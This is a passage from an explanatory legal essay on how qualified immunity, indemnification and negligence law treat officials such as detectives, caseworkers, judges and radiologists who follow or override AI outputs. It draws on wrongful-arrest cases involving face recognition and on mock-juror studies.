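Officers may not know how rarely their colleagues pay, and their employers sometimes give them the opposite impression. The risk manager of San Bernardino County, California, told Schwartz that the county regularly wrote to officers reserving the right to withdraw its promise to pay. When anxious officers called, he assured them that the county would cover them in the end. He left it unsettled whether the county would pay because that helped in negotiations with the other side.

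City and state lawyers have used the same uncertainty in court. When a man sued California Highway Patrol officers for retaliating against him, the officers testified about how little money they had. The jury still awarded about $4 million in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the award to $55,000, partly because the original sum would have ruined the officers. The Highway Patrol then settled the case for $2 million and paid all of it. Officers who followed only the trial could easily have concluded that a lawsuit might bankrupt them.

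In the *2023 Critical Issues in Policing Survey* (Martin and Drew, 2025), more than six in ten of 3,843 serving officers had serious concerns about criminal prosecution and civil lawsuits. The Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, ran the survey with Griffith University in Australia. Serving and retired officers together ranked the removal of qualified immunity as the third most serious issue facing the profession, behind insufficient staffing and violence against police. Officers chose whether to take part, and the union planned to use the results for lobbying, so the figures may overstate how common the worry is. They also don't show whether worried officers do their jobs differently.

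Lawsuits are fairly common. *Suing Cops and Corrections Officers* (Hall, Ventura and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of 607 police and jail officers in one southern county. Of the police officers, 27% had been sued over their work, as had 37% of the most experienced police and jail officers. A sizeable minority of all respondents thought that fear of liability hindered their performance. Police officers in that county had a real chance of being sued, even though officers elsewhere almost never had to pay.

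Researchers who asked about particular situations found that the threat of a lawsuit had less effect. Garrison (1995) surveyed 50 officers in Pennsylvania for *Law Enforcement Civil Liability Under Federal Law and Attitudes on Civil Liability*. Schwartz reports that 62% of them believed lawsuits deter police officers. Yet at least 87% of officers in each type of agency said a lawsuit was not among their top ten thoughts when they stopped a car or dealt with someone in person.

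The best evidence on behaviour comes from Cincinnati, where observers accompanied police officers on 442 occasions in 1997 and 1998. Novak, Smith and Frank (2003), in *Strange Bedfellows*, compared what the officers did with their answers to a survey about liability. They looked at arrests, searches, use of force and how often officers approached suspects on their own initiative. Concern about liability influenced these decisions less than the researchers had expected. According to Schwartz, officers who had been sued before behaved more aggressively than the others. Aggressive officers are probably sued more often, so this doesn't mean that lawsuits make officers aggressive.

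Other research suggests that the threat of lawsuits does make officers less active. HKS Student Policy Review's *Duty and Liability*, which argues for keeping immunity, cites a 2017 study by Willard Oliver in which officers "almost universally" mentioned civil litigation as a main reason for withdrawing from active police work. Officers may cite lawsuits when they also have other reasons for doing less, such as public criticism or low morale, so the Cincinnati observations are stronger evidence. But the Cincinnati officers already had immunity, so their behaviour does not show what officers would do without it.

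Even when an officer is indemnified, a lawsuit takes up time with documents, interviews and court appearances. The officer may have to explain the lawsuit to a bank when applying for a loan, and may worry about discipline, promotion or the expense to the department. The law professor John Jeffries, who taught police officers at the FBI Academy for about twenty years, was struck by how much they disliked lawsuits even when they were sure they would not have to pay.

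A lawsuit may harm an officer's career less than officers fear. In earlier research, Schwartz found that many departments knew little about the lawsuits against their officers. Unless someone raised the allegations separately, these departments did not investigate them or discipline anyone. A newspaper report or an internal complaint may therefore damage a detective's career more than a large settlement does.

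If the city will pay damages whether an official wrongly follows an AI output or wrongly overrides it, the prospect of damages does not make one choice safer than the other. One may still be safer because of how a supervisor would react, what would go in a disciplinary file, or what the press would report.

### Federal employees

An immigration officer or federal benefit manager who relies on a faulty AI output has even less reason to fear damages. Section 1983 covers people who use state authority, so it does not normally apply to federal employees. The Westfall Act of 1988 protects them almost completely from personal liability for ordinary wrongs such as negligence. Once the Attorney General certifies that an employee was acting within the scope of the job, the United States replaces the employee as the defendant.

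The claim then continues under the Federal Tort Claims Act, and the employee pays nothing. As the legal website Lawfare explains, that statute does not allow punitive damages, a judge decides the case without a jury, and exceptions rule out some claims entirely. Because of those exceptions, the injured person may receive nothing.

The Westfall Act does not block claims that a federal employee violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court first allowed people to seek damages for such violations in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), but it has since made these claims very difficult to bring. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border alleged that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground and, after he complained, reported him to the tax authorities. The Court refused to allow his claims, holding that judges should not extend *Bivens* to a new kind of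 case if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide whether to allow damages.

The Court has restricted these claims over the years partly because of the burden of personal liability. *The Myth of Personal Liability* (Pfander, Reinert and Schwartz, 2020) studied who pays when such claims succeed, and concluded that the threat to individual officers was "much more theoretical than real". The officers' agencies did not pay by indemnifying them either. If federal employees still follow or avoid AI to protect themselves, they are probably more worried about their careers or reputations than about damages.

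### Whether indemnification makes immunity unnecessary

Schwartz argues that the concern about personal ruin raised in *Harlow* no longer justifies qualified immunity for the police, citing the Supreme Court's own decisions. The Court has denied qualified immunity to private prison guards, partly because their employers' insurance reduces the fear of liability. It has also denied immunity to cities, because the money comes from the public treasury rather than from an official's pocket. Both reasons apply to a police officer whose city pays every award.

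Defenders of immunity can accept Schwartz's figures and still disagree with her conclusion, because indemnification pays the award but immunity can end a case early and spare the officer months of litigation. Schwartz replies that available studies show lawsuits have little effect on what officers do, and she cites scholars who doubt that judges can often decide on immunity before hearing the facts. Immunity also saves cities money. Schwartz acknowledges this as a possible justification, but it is different from the Court's concern about timid officers. If the aim is to protect public budgets, the saving comes at the expense of the person who spent a night in jail.

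Mandery took excessive caution more seriously. Officials who don't know exactly what the law requires may refuse to make lawful arrests. But he thought qualified immunity had come close to absolute immunity, and he compared officials with it to car owners who stop locking their doors because they have theft insurance. He was less worried about senior officials, because elections and other checks restrain them. He suggested replacing immunity with indemnification for police officers and others who do the same job as many colleagues.

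Indemnification also weakens officers' incentives to be careful, since they pay nothing under either rule. But with indemnification, the injured person receives compensation and the employer has a financial reason to improve its training and supervision. For AI, that pressure would fall on the department that bought the software and decides how detectives may use it.

After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, Colorado and New Mexico passed laws that withdrew immunity as a defence for officers in certain civil rights suits. Colorado also made some officers pay a capped share of the damages. In *Watching the Sky Not Fall*, Reinert, Schwartz and Pfander compared these states with Utah and Washington, which made no similar changes. They found no significant increase in lawsuits, payouts, insurance premiums or staff turnover, according to the abstract, which the law professor Christopher Robinette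 published on his blog. They describe the study as preliminary.

By contrast, in a survey of Colorado police chiefs and sheriffs reported by Scripps News, 65% of officers who had left law enforcement in the past year named the new law among their top reasons. The law made other changes besides ending immunity, and the survey did not compare Colorado with states that kept immunity. The four-state study is therefore better evidence on resignations, but it did not measure whether the officers who stayed made fewer arrests or took fewer risks, which was the Supreme Court's main worry in *Harlow*.

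## How courts treat officials who acted on an AI output

Whether a detective has to defend a lawsuit over a false facial recognition match depends largely on what the detective did between the match and the arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let an innocent man sue a detective over his arrest, which the detective had allegedly based on the match alone. In August 2025 a federal judge in Michigan rejected an innocent woman's claim against an officer over her arrest. That officer had sought a warrant after a crime victim picked the woman out of a photo line-up.

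Few court cases involve officials who acted on an AI output. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, count fourteen people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on face recognition. Several of the resulting lawsuits ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to explain what the Constitution requires of an officer who uses this software.

### Probable cause

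Police need probable cause to arrest someone. A court opinion published by FindLaw, citing the Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), defines this as a "fair probability", which a judge assesses with practical common sense. For an arrest, this is the probability that the person committed a crime, and the Supreme Court has declined to turn it into a percentage. Courts consider what the officer knew at the time, so the arrest of an innocent person can be lawful. The man in the phone shop case would have to show that the detective's evidence was too weak, because proving that he was at home during the robbery would not be enough.

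*Gates* began with an anonymous letter that accused an Illinois couple of dealing drugs and described how they would collect their next supply from Florida. The Supreme Court thought the letter alone could not justify a search, but the police had then confirmed much of the trip it described. Like the letter, a face match gives an officer a suspect without a reason the officer can question, and the officer may not know how often the source is wrong.

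Face recognition software ranks the photos in a database by how closely they resemble the image from the crime scene. It can produce a closest match even if the culprit's photo isn't there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the database contains the culprit in 40% of searches, and that the software ranks the right photo first in 90% of those searches. The top result is then correct in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of all searches. A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy even though nearly two in three top results were wrong.

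The Court in *Gates* did not say whether 36% would be a fair probability. *Plausible Cause*, an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, argues that probable cause was never about numbers. On this view, the police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine the explanation. A match alone would then not establish probable cause, however accurate the software was. That seems too strict if the software is nearly always right, but officers can seldom know whether it is that reliable on a particular blurred image. They can usually explain other evidence, such as phone records, much more easily.

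### How clear the law must be

Even if the detective lacked probable cause, qualified immunity bars damages unless earlier law had made the illegality clear. The result often depends on how specifically the judge describes the right. Every officer knows that an arrest requires probable cause, so if that description were specific enough, immunity would protect hardly anyone accused of a false arrest. The Supreme Court therefore held in *Anderson v. Creighton* that the right must be described specifically enough for a reasonable official to have understood that the particular conduct was illegal. But a judge who requires an earlier ruling on similar software, a similar image and a similar investigation will rarely find one.

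The shortage of rulings can last for years, partly because judges can grant immunity without deciding whether the officer broke the law. Cushing's *Qualified immunity* quotes the federal appeals judge Don Willett, who called this a Catch-22: "Plaintiffs must produce precedent even as fewer courts are producing precedent." A trial judge's decision helps the next plaintiff only a little, because it does not bind other judges.

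Plaintiffs do not always need a closely matching precedent. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), the Supreme Court denied immunity to Alabama prison guards who had handcuffed a prisoner to a post in the sun, and said that officials can have fair warning that their conduct is unlawful even in novel circumstances. An arrest based only on a software result might be obviously unlawful enough to fit this rule, but an arrest that also rests on some weak supporting evidence is much less likely to fit it.

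Judges disagree about whether officials had fair warning that their conduct was unlawful, even when no new technology is involved. *Ciria v. Gerrans* (2026), a federal appeals case in the Ninth Circuit, concerned a 1990 murder investigation. The majority held that, on the plaintiff's version of the facts, nobody could reasonably argue that the officers had probable cause, and that the law at the time gave them fair warning. The dissenting judge would have granted immunity even if the officers had violated the plaintiff's rights, because he did not think the law was clear in March 1990.

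Judges disagree about when police may search the records that automatic licence plate readers store of where a car has been. Reason's *No warrant, no suspicion, no problem* (2026) describes courts that approved warrantless searches of records from Flock, a company whose cameras log passing cars. But Koebler's *Watch Footage of the Flock Search a Judge Ruled Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that a judge found such a search illegal. While courts remain divided, an officer sued over one of these searches has a strong claim to immunity.

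### Acting on an unchecked match

The Kentucky plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, went to jail after Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, used face recognition to identify a suspect in a cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Vizcay Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution, which means causing someone to be charged with a crime without probable cause.

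Kilmer replied that Vizcay Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Judge S. Chad Meredith rejected this argument on 6 November 2026, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Because this describes the right broadly, without mentioning the brand of software or the quality of the image, a plaintiff needs no earlier case about face recognition. The officer only has to know that an accusation from an unchecked source is not probable cause, which *Gates* had made fairly plain in 1983.

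Kilmer could answer that software with a measured error rate is more reliable than an anonymous letter. The argument would be stronger if he had known the error rate for images like his and told the judge who issued the warrant. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that the judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Vizcay Osorio. Courts generally give a warrant no weight if the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge and an accurate application would have failed.

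Meredith was deciding whether to dismiss the case at the outset, so he had to assume the allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the evidence may show that he checked more than alleged. An officer in his position can appeal a denial of immunity before trial. Kentucky and Michigan are in the same federal appeals circuit, so a published appeal decision could make the law clear for officers in both states.

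A similar dispute arose over a plate reader in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014). The device misread one digit of Denise Green's licence plate and flagged her car as stolen. The officers using it could not make out the plate in its photo. The stolen vehicle was a truck, and Green was driving a Lexus. A sergeant who heard the report on the radio stopped her without reading the whole plate. Officers pointed guns at Green and handcuffed her.

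The trial judge in *Green* ruled for the officers, but the Ninth Circuit reversed and refused to grant the sergeant immunity at that stage. It left a jury to decide whether he had acted reasonably in relying on a result he hadn't verified. The sergeant could have checked the plate by looking at the car in front of him. A detective can't check a face match so quickly, so *Green* is a weaker precedent for face recognition than it first appears. It still shows that a court can apply ordinary rules about suspicion to an automated error without waiting for law specific to the device.

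### When an eyewitness confirms the match

The Michigan case began in January 2023, when a man told Detroit police that he had given a lift to a woman he didn't know and that an associate of hers later took his car at gunpoint. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), the investigating officer found footage of a woman returning the man's phone to a petrol station and requested a face recognition search. The search produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to one, Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues reviewed and confirmed his choice.

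The next day the victim picked Woodruff's photo from a line-up. He said he recognised her from the hours they had spent together, and he said yes when the officer asked whether he was sure. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the arrest warrant.

There were reasons for doubt. The photo of Woodruff was eight years old, and the victim had suggested that the woman might have drugged him. He also said her name was Trinidad, and a man police caught driving the stolen car recognised her picture and gave the same name.

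A separate team arrested Woodruff on 16 February. The investigating officer realised immediately that they had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and had a large tattoo that the suspect lacked. But the officer testified that she could not just disregard a valid warrant. She told a magistrate about the mistake and tried to reach the prosecutor's office. Woodruff spent about ten hours in jail, where she had contractions, and the charges remained in place until 7 March.

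Judge Judith Levy found the arrest and detention troubling but dismissed the lawsuit because Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to the Associated Press' *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. The officer had not immediately known of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out. An arrest with probable cause does not violate the Fourth Amendment, however clear the law on face recognition might be. Woodruff's lawyer said that investigators should have investigated further. The Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* reported that an appeal was under way.

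The Kentucky and Michigan rulings are compatible. Meredith had only the plaintiff's allegations, in which the match was the only evidence, while Levy had testimony and documents, including a victim's statement that he was sure of his identification. Courts have long accepted an eyewitness identification as probable cause unless the officer had reason to distrust it.

Official approval gives an officer further, but not complete, protection. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), the Supreme Court held that even if a judge signed the warrant, an officer can be liable if a reasonably trained colleague would have known that the evidence was too weak to justify applying for it. But in *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the Court described a magistrate's approval as the clearest sign that officers had acted reasonably. The Court also counted it in the officers' favour that they had consulted supervisors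 and a prosecutor. A detective with doubts therefore has a legal reason to collect approvals, even from people who know less about the case.

Approvals also spread the decision among people the victim may be unable to sue, such as the magistrate and the prosecutor. Woodruff sued Detroit as well, but the court dismissed the city by agreement in November 2024. That left the investigating officer as the only defendant, although six other people had chosen Woodruff as a lead or approved the steps that led to her arrest.

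The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* describes the same defences in an earlier Detroit case. Police kept Michael Oliver in jail for more than two days over a stolen phone, after a detective ran a face search on a distorted still from a video. The detective argued that an eyewitness had supplied probable cause, that the warrant was valid on its face and that he had not personally arrested anyone. He also claimed qualified immunity. The defendants added that a state court had already found probable cause, so Oliver could not dispute it again.

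No judge ruled on these arguments, because the defendants withdrew their motion during settlement talks and Oliver accepted $110,000. The same detective was a defendant in *Williams v. City of Detroit* (2024), which Robert Williams brought after police wrongly accused him of shoplifting. Detroit settled that case too, paying Williams $300,000. It also offered Woodruff a settlement before she lost her case.

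### What the officer tells the judge

A warrant protects an officer less if the application left out important facts. Robert Dillon alleges such an omission in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026). Face recognition software identified him as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, five hours away according to the ACLU of Florida, which is part of his legal team. He had told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and a search of plate reader records had found no sign of his car near the restaurant.

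The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) alleges that police concealed evidence of Dillon's innocence when they obtained the warrant. He filed the suit in June 2026, and these are still one side's claims. If he proves them, he will have a stronger argument than Woodruff had, because he will have shown that police knew of evidence against the match before they arrested him. A missing plate record does not clear someone by itself, since a suspect could travel in another car, but a judge deciding whether the match was enough for a warrant would want to know about it.

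Officers sometimes don't mention the software in their warrant applications. Police arrested Randal Reid, a Georgia man, for thefts in Louisiana after a detective's application attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention face recognition. Reid sued, and the case settled. In *State v. Tolbert*, a Cleveland murder case, the ACLU of Ohio supported the defendant and said police had improperly hidden their reliance on a face match when they applied for a search warrant.

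Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains how officers can hide an AI identification behind evidence they found later. A police report might say only that officers "identified the suspect vehicle" after reviewing footage and investigating further. The case then appears to rest on the vehicle or a confession. A defendant who doesn't know about the AI cannot challenge its accuracy, and someone who might have a good claim for damages may never learn of it.

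Disclosing AI use can also hurt the officer's case. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona judge who released a suspected drunk driver, finding no probable cause after learning that the arresting officer had used AI to help write the arrest report. Nobody had to pay damages, but other officers could conclude that not mentioning AI is safer. Meredith's ruling gives them the opposite incentive, because an officer who gives an incomplete account can lose the protection of a warrant, but only if the missing facts eventually come out.

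### Department policy as evidence

Vizcay Osorio alleges in his complaint that the Florence police department allowed officers to use face matches only as investigative leads, not to establish a suspect's identity. This helps him show that a reasonable officer there would have known the match was not enough. It may also support a claim for punitive damages, since ignoring a warning looks more reckless than never having received one.

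However, breaking a department rule does not in itself violate the Constitution, and the Supreme Court held in *Davis v. Scherer* (1984) that officials do not lose qualified immunity merely because they broke a regulation. If they did, a department with a strict policy would expose its officers to more lawsuits than a department with no policy, which would discourage departments from writing strict rules.

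The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) tries to limit this risk in a template face recognition policy for the state's police, under which a violation "can only form the basis for internal discipline and/or criminal charges". A plaintiff could probably still show the policy to a federal court as evidence of what the officer knew, because the claim would be based on the Constitution.

The ACLU of Maryland says that in most of the known wrongful arrests involving face recognition, police had received a warning about relying on the results. These cases include only warnings that failed, so they do not show how often warnings work. They do suggest that a printed warning is a weak safeguard when the department's daily practice contradicts it.

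A case from Reno, Nevada, shows how department practice can complicate an officer's responsibility. A casino's face recognition system matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned, and Richard Jager, a police officer, arrested Killinger. Killinger sued Jager, who testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that trusting the software was department practice.

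A court judges an arrest by what the officer knew when he made it, so the admission does not settle Jager's liability. The testimony about department practice could help him argue that he behaved like his colleagues, but a common practice can still be unreasonable. His testimony may be more useful against the city, because it suggests a custom for which the city could be liable.

### Judges who rely on AI

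Judges are in a much safer position than police officers. In 2026, a federal court held that a judge accused of relying entirely on AI for a decision was still immune from civil suits, according to *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, by the AI news site AInauten. The report does not name the case, but says the court did not decide whether using AI in this way was lawful or ethical.

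The reported result follows from much older law. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), a judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter without appointing anyone to represent the girl. The girl was told she was having her appendix removed. The Supreme Court held that the judge was immune, because approving petitions is a normal judicial function and he had not acted in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. A judge who signs a ruling written by AI is also performing a judicial function, so a plaintiff can't defeat the immunity by showing that the judge never read the ruling.

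A judge's absolute immunity depends on the type of task. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a judge who had demoted and dismissed a probation officer, because managing staff is administrative work. A judge could therefore face a suit for using AI to decide which employee to dismiss, but not for using it to decide a bail hearing.

Absolute immunity protects judges from damages, but a higher court can still overturn their rulings, a disciplinary body can investigate them, and voters can remove those who are elected. If a detective seeking a warrant and the magistrate who issues it both accept the same false match without question, the victim can sue only the detective, even though the magistrate's job is to check the detective's evidence.

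### Corroboration and formality

An officer who compared the Kentucky and Michigan rulings could reasonably conclude that a face match needs one more step before an arrest. That conclusion serves the public well if the step produces evidence that corroborates the match, but less well if the officer only learns which step courts accept.

A photo line-up can be either. The software chose the suspect because of a resemblance to the culprit, so an innocent person in the line-up is likely to be a look-alike. Suppose, as before, that the top match is correct 36% of the time, and that a witness who sees the culprit's photo picks it 70% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent stranger only 10% of the time, a pick raises the probability that the suspect is guilty to

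(0.36 × 0.7) / (0.36 × 0.7 + 0.64 × 0.1) = 80%

But if the witness would pick an innocent look-alike 50% of the time, the probability rises only to

(0.36 × 0.7) / (0.36 × 0.7 + 0.64 × 0.5) = 44%

The file would contain the same confident identification in both cases. The Associated Press reports that Detroit police have since changed their rules and no longer make arrests based on line-ups generated from a face recognition search. So the identification that helped the officer defeat Woodruff's claim would no longer justify an arrest under the department's policy.

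A judge's signature on a warrant may also reflect only a brief review. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studied more than 33,000 reviews in Utah's electronic warrant system. Judges approved about 98% of them, and the median review took three minutes. That leaves little time to discover that an identification came from software, especially if police don't disclose this in the application. Still, the high approval rate could mean that police apply only when they have good evidence, and a simple application may not need a long review.

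A more useful check is one that could clear the suspect. Visiting Woodruff before applying for the warrant would probably have cleared her, because the officer could tell on sight that she was the wrong woman. But a visit might warn a guilty suspect, and the officer did not need one to win the lawsuit.

In the illustrative model, a formality can make defensive deference worse. With a 0.1 chance of a penalty for wrongly following the AI and a 0.4 chance for wrongly overriding it, a self-protective official follows the output unless more than 80% sure that it is wrong. Suppose a line-up and a supervisor's approval cut the chance of a penalty for wrongly following the AI to 0.02 but provide no new information about the suspect. The threshold rises to 0.4 / (0.02 + 0.4), or about 95%. An official who is 90% sure the match is wrong would override it without these steps but seek the warrant with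 them.

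## What counts as careless use of AI, and how jurors and the public judge it

A caseworker can use a risk score carelessly without violating anyone's constitutional rights. State negligence law covers this kind of mistake, and it compares the caseworker's conduct with what a reasonable person in the same role would have done. When immunity keeps a case out of court, supervisors, official inquiries and newspapers apply much the same standard.

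*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that someone suing for negligence in the United States generally has to prove: a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a close enough legal connection to the injury, and damages. Suppose a benefit manager stops a disabled man's payments because an AI tool has flagged his claim as fraudulent. The man had sent a letter explaining the suspicious bank deposit, but the manager never opened it. Ignoring the letter could be a breach. To prove factual causation, the man must show that the payments would have continued if the manager had read the letter, so he loses if it was too vague to change anyone's mind, however careless the manager was. He must also show that the manager could have foreseen the kind of harm he suffered, such as losing his home.

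### The reasonable official

It is hard to say what a reasonable official does with a new tool, because few officials have used it for long. Doctors have more guidance. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that American courts traditionally compared a physician with other physicians, and expert witnesses told the jury what was customary. Some states now ask more broadly what a reasonable physician would have done. *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine* explains that Canadian courts consider the physician's specialty, training, setting and available resources. If courts treated officials the same way, a caseworker with sixty families to visit would not have to check a risk score as thoroughly as one with ten.

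Customary practice changes as tools spread. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a review, reports an emerging argument that physicians could be negligent for failing to use a highly accurate AI tool that would have prevented an error. Courts can also require a technology before it becomes customary. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most owners did not supply radios. An agency that refused to use a well-tested AI tool could face a similar argument, unless immunity covered its choice of equipment.

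Caseworkers and benefit managers often have no professional consensus on how to use an AI score, so their agency's manual may be the best evidence of what is reasonable. If the manual requires staff to read the whole file before acting on a fraud flag, a manager who skips the file looks careless. Courts usually treat such a rule as evidence of reasonable care rather than as the legal standard itself, because an employer may require more care than the law does. A badly written manual can also make poor decisions look reasonable, for example if it requires staff to follow every high score unless a supervisor approves an override.

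### Gross negligence and recklessness

In states that protect public employees unless they are grossly negligent, overlooking one letter on a busy afternoon would probably not make the manager liable. Liability would be more likely if the manager had heard that half of the tool's fraud flags were false and still stopped payments to 200 people without opening any of their files. A Michigan jury could reasonably conclude that this showed a substantial lack of concern about whether anyone got hurt, which is part of that state's definition of gross negligence.

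Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Suppose the manager reads the disabled man's letter and believes it, but stops his payments anyway because head office counts overrides. This is defensive deference, and the law on recklessness treats it as worse than overtrust, as does the law on punitive damages.

An AI warning can also make a wrong override look reckless. If a caseworker overrides a child's high risk score and the child is then badly hurt, the child's lawyer can use the score to prove that the caseworker knew of the danger. Without the tool, the lawyer would need other evidence of what the caseworker knew.

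### How a warning looks after the harm

Negligence law judges a decision by what the official knew or should have known at the time. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm.

Suppose visiting a suspect before seeking a warrant costs $300 in staff time, and a wrongful arrest does $50,000 of harm. If the visit has a 0.4% chance of preventing a wrongful arrest, its expected benefit is $200, so a reasonable detective could skip it. But jurors hear about the case only after police have arrested an innocent person. Because of hindsight bias, people who know that an event happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. A juror who now puts the chance at 5% would value the visit at $2,500 and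 find the detective careless.

An AI warning on file probably makes this bias worse. Suppose a tool rates 100 families as high risk, and children in five of them later suffer serious harm. When a caseworker saw one of these ratings, there was a 95% chance that no serious harm would follow. But an inquiry into a child's death starts with a case where the warning was right and the caseworker ignored it. Investigators may never see the files on the 95 false alarms.

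Several research teams have tested how people judge a professional who followed or rejected an AI output. Participants always learned that someone had been harmed, so the results show which uses of AI people forgive most easily when they know about the harm, but not how much hindsight affected their judgments.

### Rejecting advice about chemotherapy

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital used routinely recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. In all four versions, the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician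 could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after excluding the other participants, most of whom had failed questions about the scenario.

Six years later, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reported a replication that included 1,202 American adults surveyed in 2023. The table shows Americans' average ratings in both experiments. A higher rating means participants thought the physician's decision was more reasonable, so the physician would be less likely to be liable.

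| Dose the physician gave | AI recommended it (2020) | AI recommended the other dose (2020) | AI recommended it (2023) | AI recommended the other dose (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In a 2020 study, participants rated a physician who gave the dose the AI recommended 1.22 points higher than one who gave the same dose against its advice, whether or not the dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Participants therefore cared more about whether the physician followed the AI than about whether the treatment was standard.

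This surprised some legal scholars, who had expected physicians to face more liability for following unusual AI advice. A physician who received a nonstandard recommendation scored slightly higher for accepting it than for keeping to the standard dose. But a judge can dismiss a claim before trial if the physician indisputably followed standard practice, regardless of what a jury would have thought about the rejected AI advice.

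By 2023, following the AI raised the rating by only 0.42 points. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the two surveys also worded the question slightly differently. Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference in ratings between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice, though rejecting standard advice still received the lowest rating.

They also asked 248 physicians at German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. These physicians were more lenient than the American public, but they too thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice from an AI (average rating 5.31) than to accept it (6.03).

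Neither experiment included a physician who used no AI. The results suggest what a physician should do after seeing a recommendation, but not whether it is safer to see one.

### Missing something that the AI found

Much like a detective checking a face match, a radiologist decides whether an image really shows what the software says it does. In a study published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes the study.

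Of the participants, 652 judged the brain bleed case and 682 judged the cancer case. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, which differed only in the information about AI. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient by deciding that the radiologist had not met the duty of care.

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
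|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors were about 17 percentage points more likely to side against a radiologist who overrode a correct AI warning about the brain bleed than against one who used no AI. In the cancer case, the difference was 13.5 points. In both cases, it did little to help the radiologist's defence if the AI had made the same mistake, since the result was not clearly different from using no AI.

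Bernstein thinks many people see AI as "magic" and expect it to be right every time, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. In support of this, when participants knew that half of the AI's alarms about brain bleeds were false, they judged the radiologist who had overridden one no more harshly than the radiologist without AI. The same information made much less difference in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought the two conditions and their outcomes differed in severity.

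It is less obvious why a very low error rate helps a radiologist when the AI also missed the bleed. The researchers think any reminder that AI makes mistakes may lead people to forgive human mistakes. Participants may also have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable system missed it.

Participants in the study did not judge any radiologist who followed a false alarm, so the results give only one of the two penalties in the illustrative model's threshold formula. A false alarm usually leads to another scan or unnecessary worry, and patients rarely sue over either. Baird describes the resulting incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He says patients then bear the cost of unnecessary tests.

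False alarms matter more in police work, because acting on one can put an innocent person in jail. A high false-alarm rate would help excuse a detective who overrode a correct match, but it would count against one who arrested someone because of a false match.

### Reading the scan twice

In a follow-up study published in Nature Health in March 2026, Bernstein, Baird and others tested whether a radiologist could reject a correct AI warning and still look careful. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke who needed a brain scan before treatment with a drug that can worsen bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

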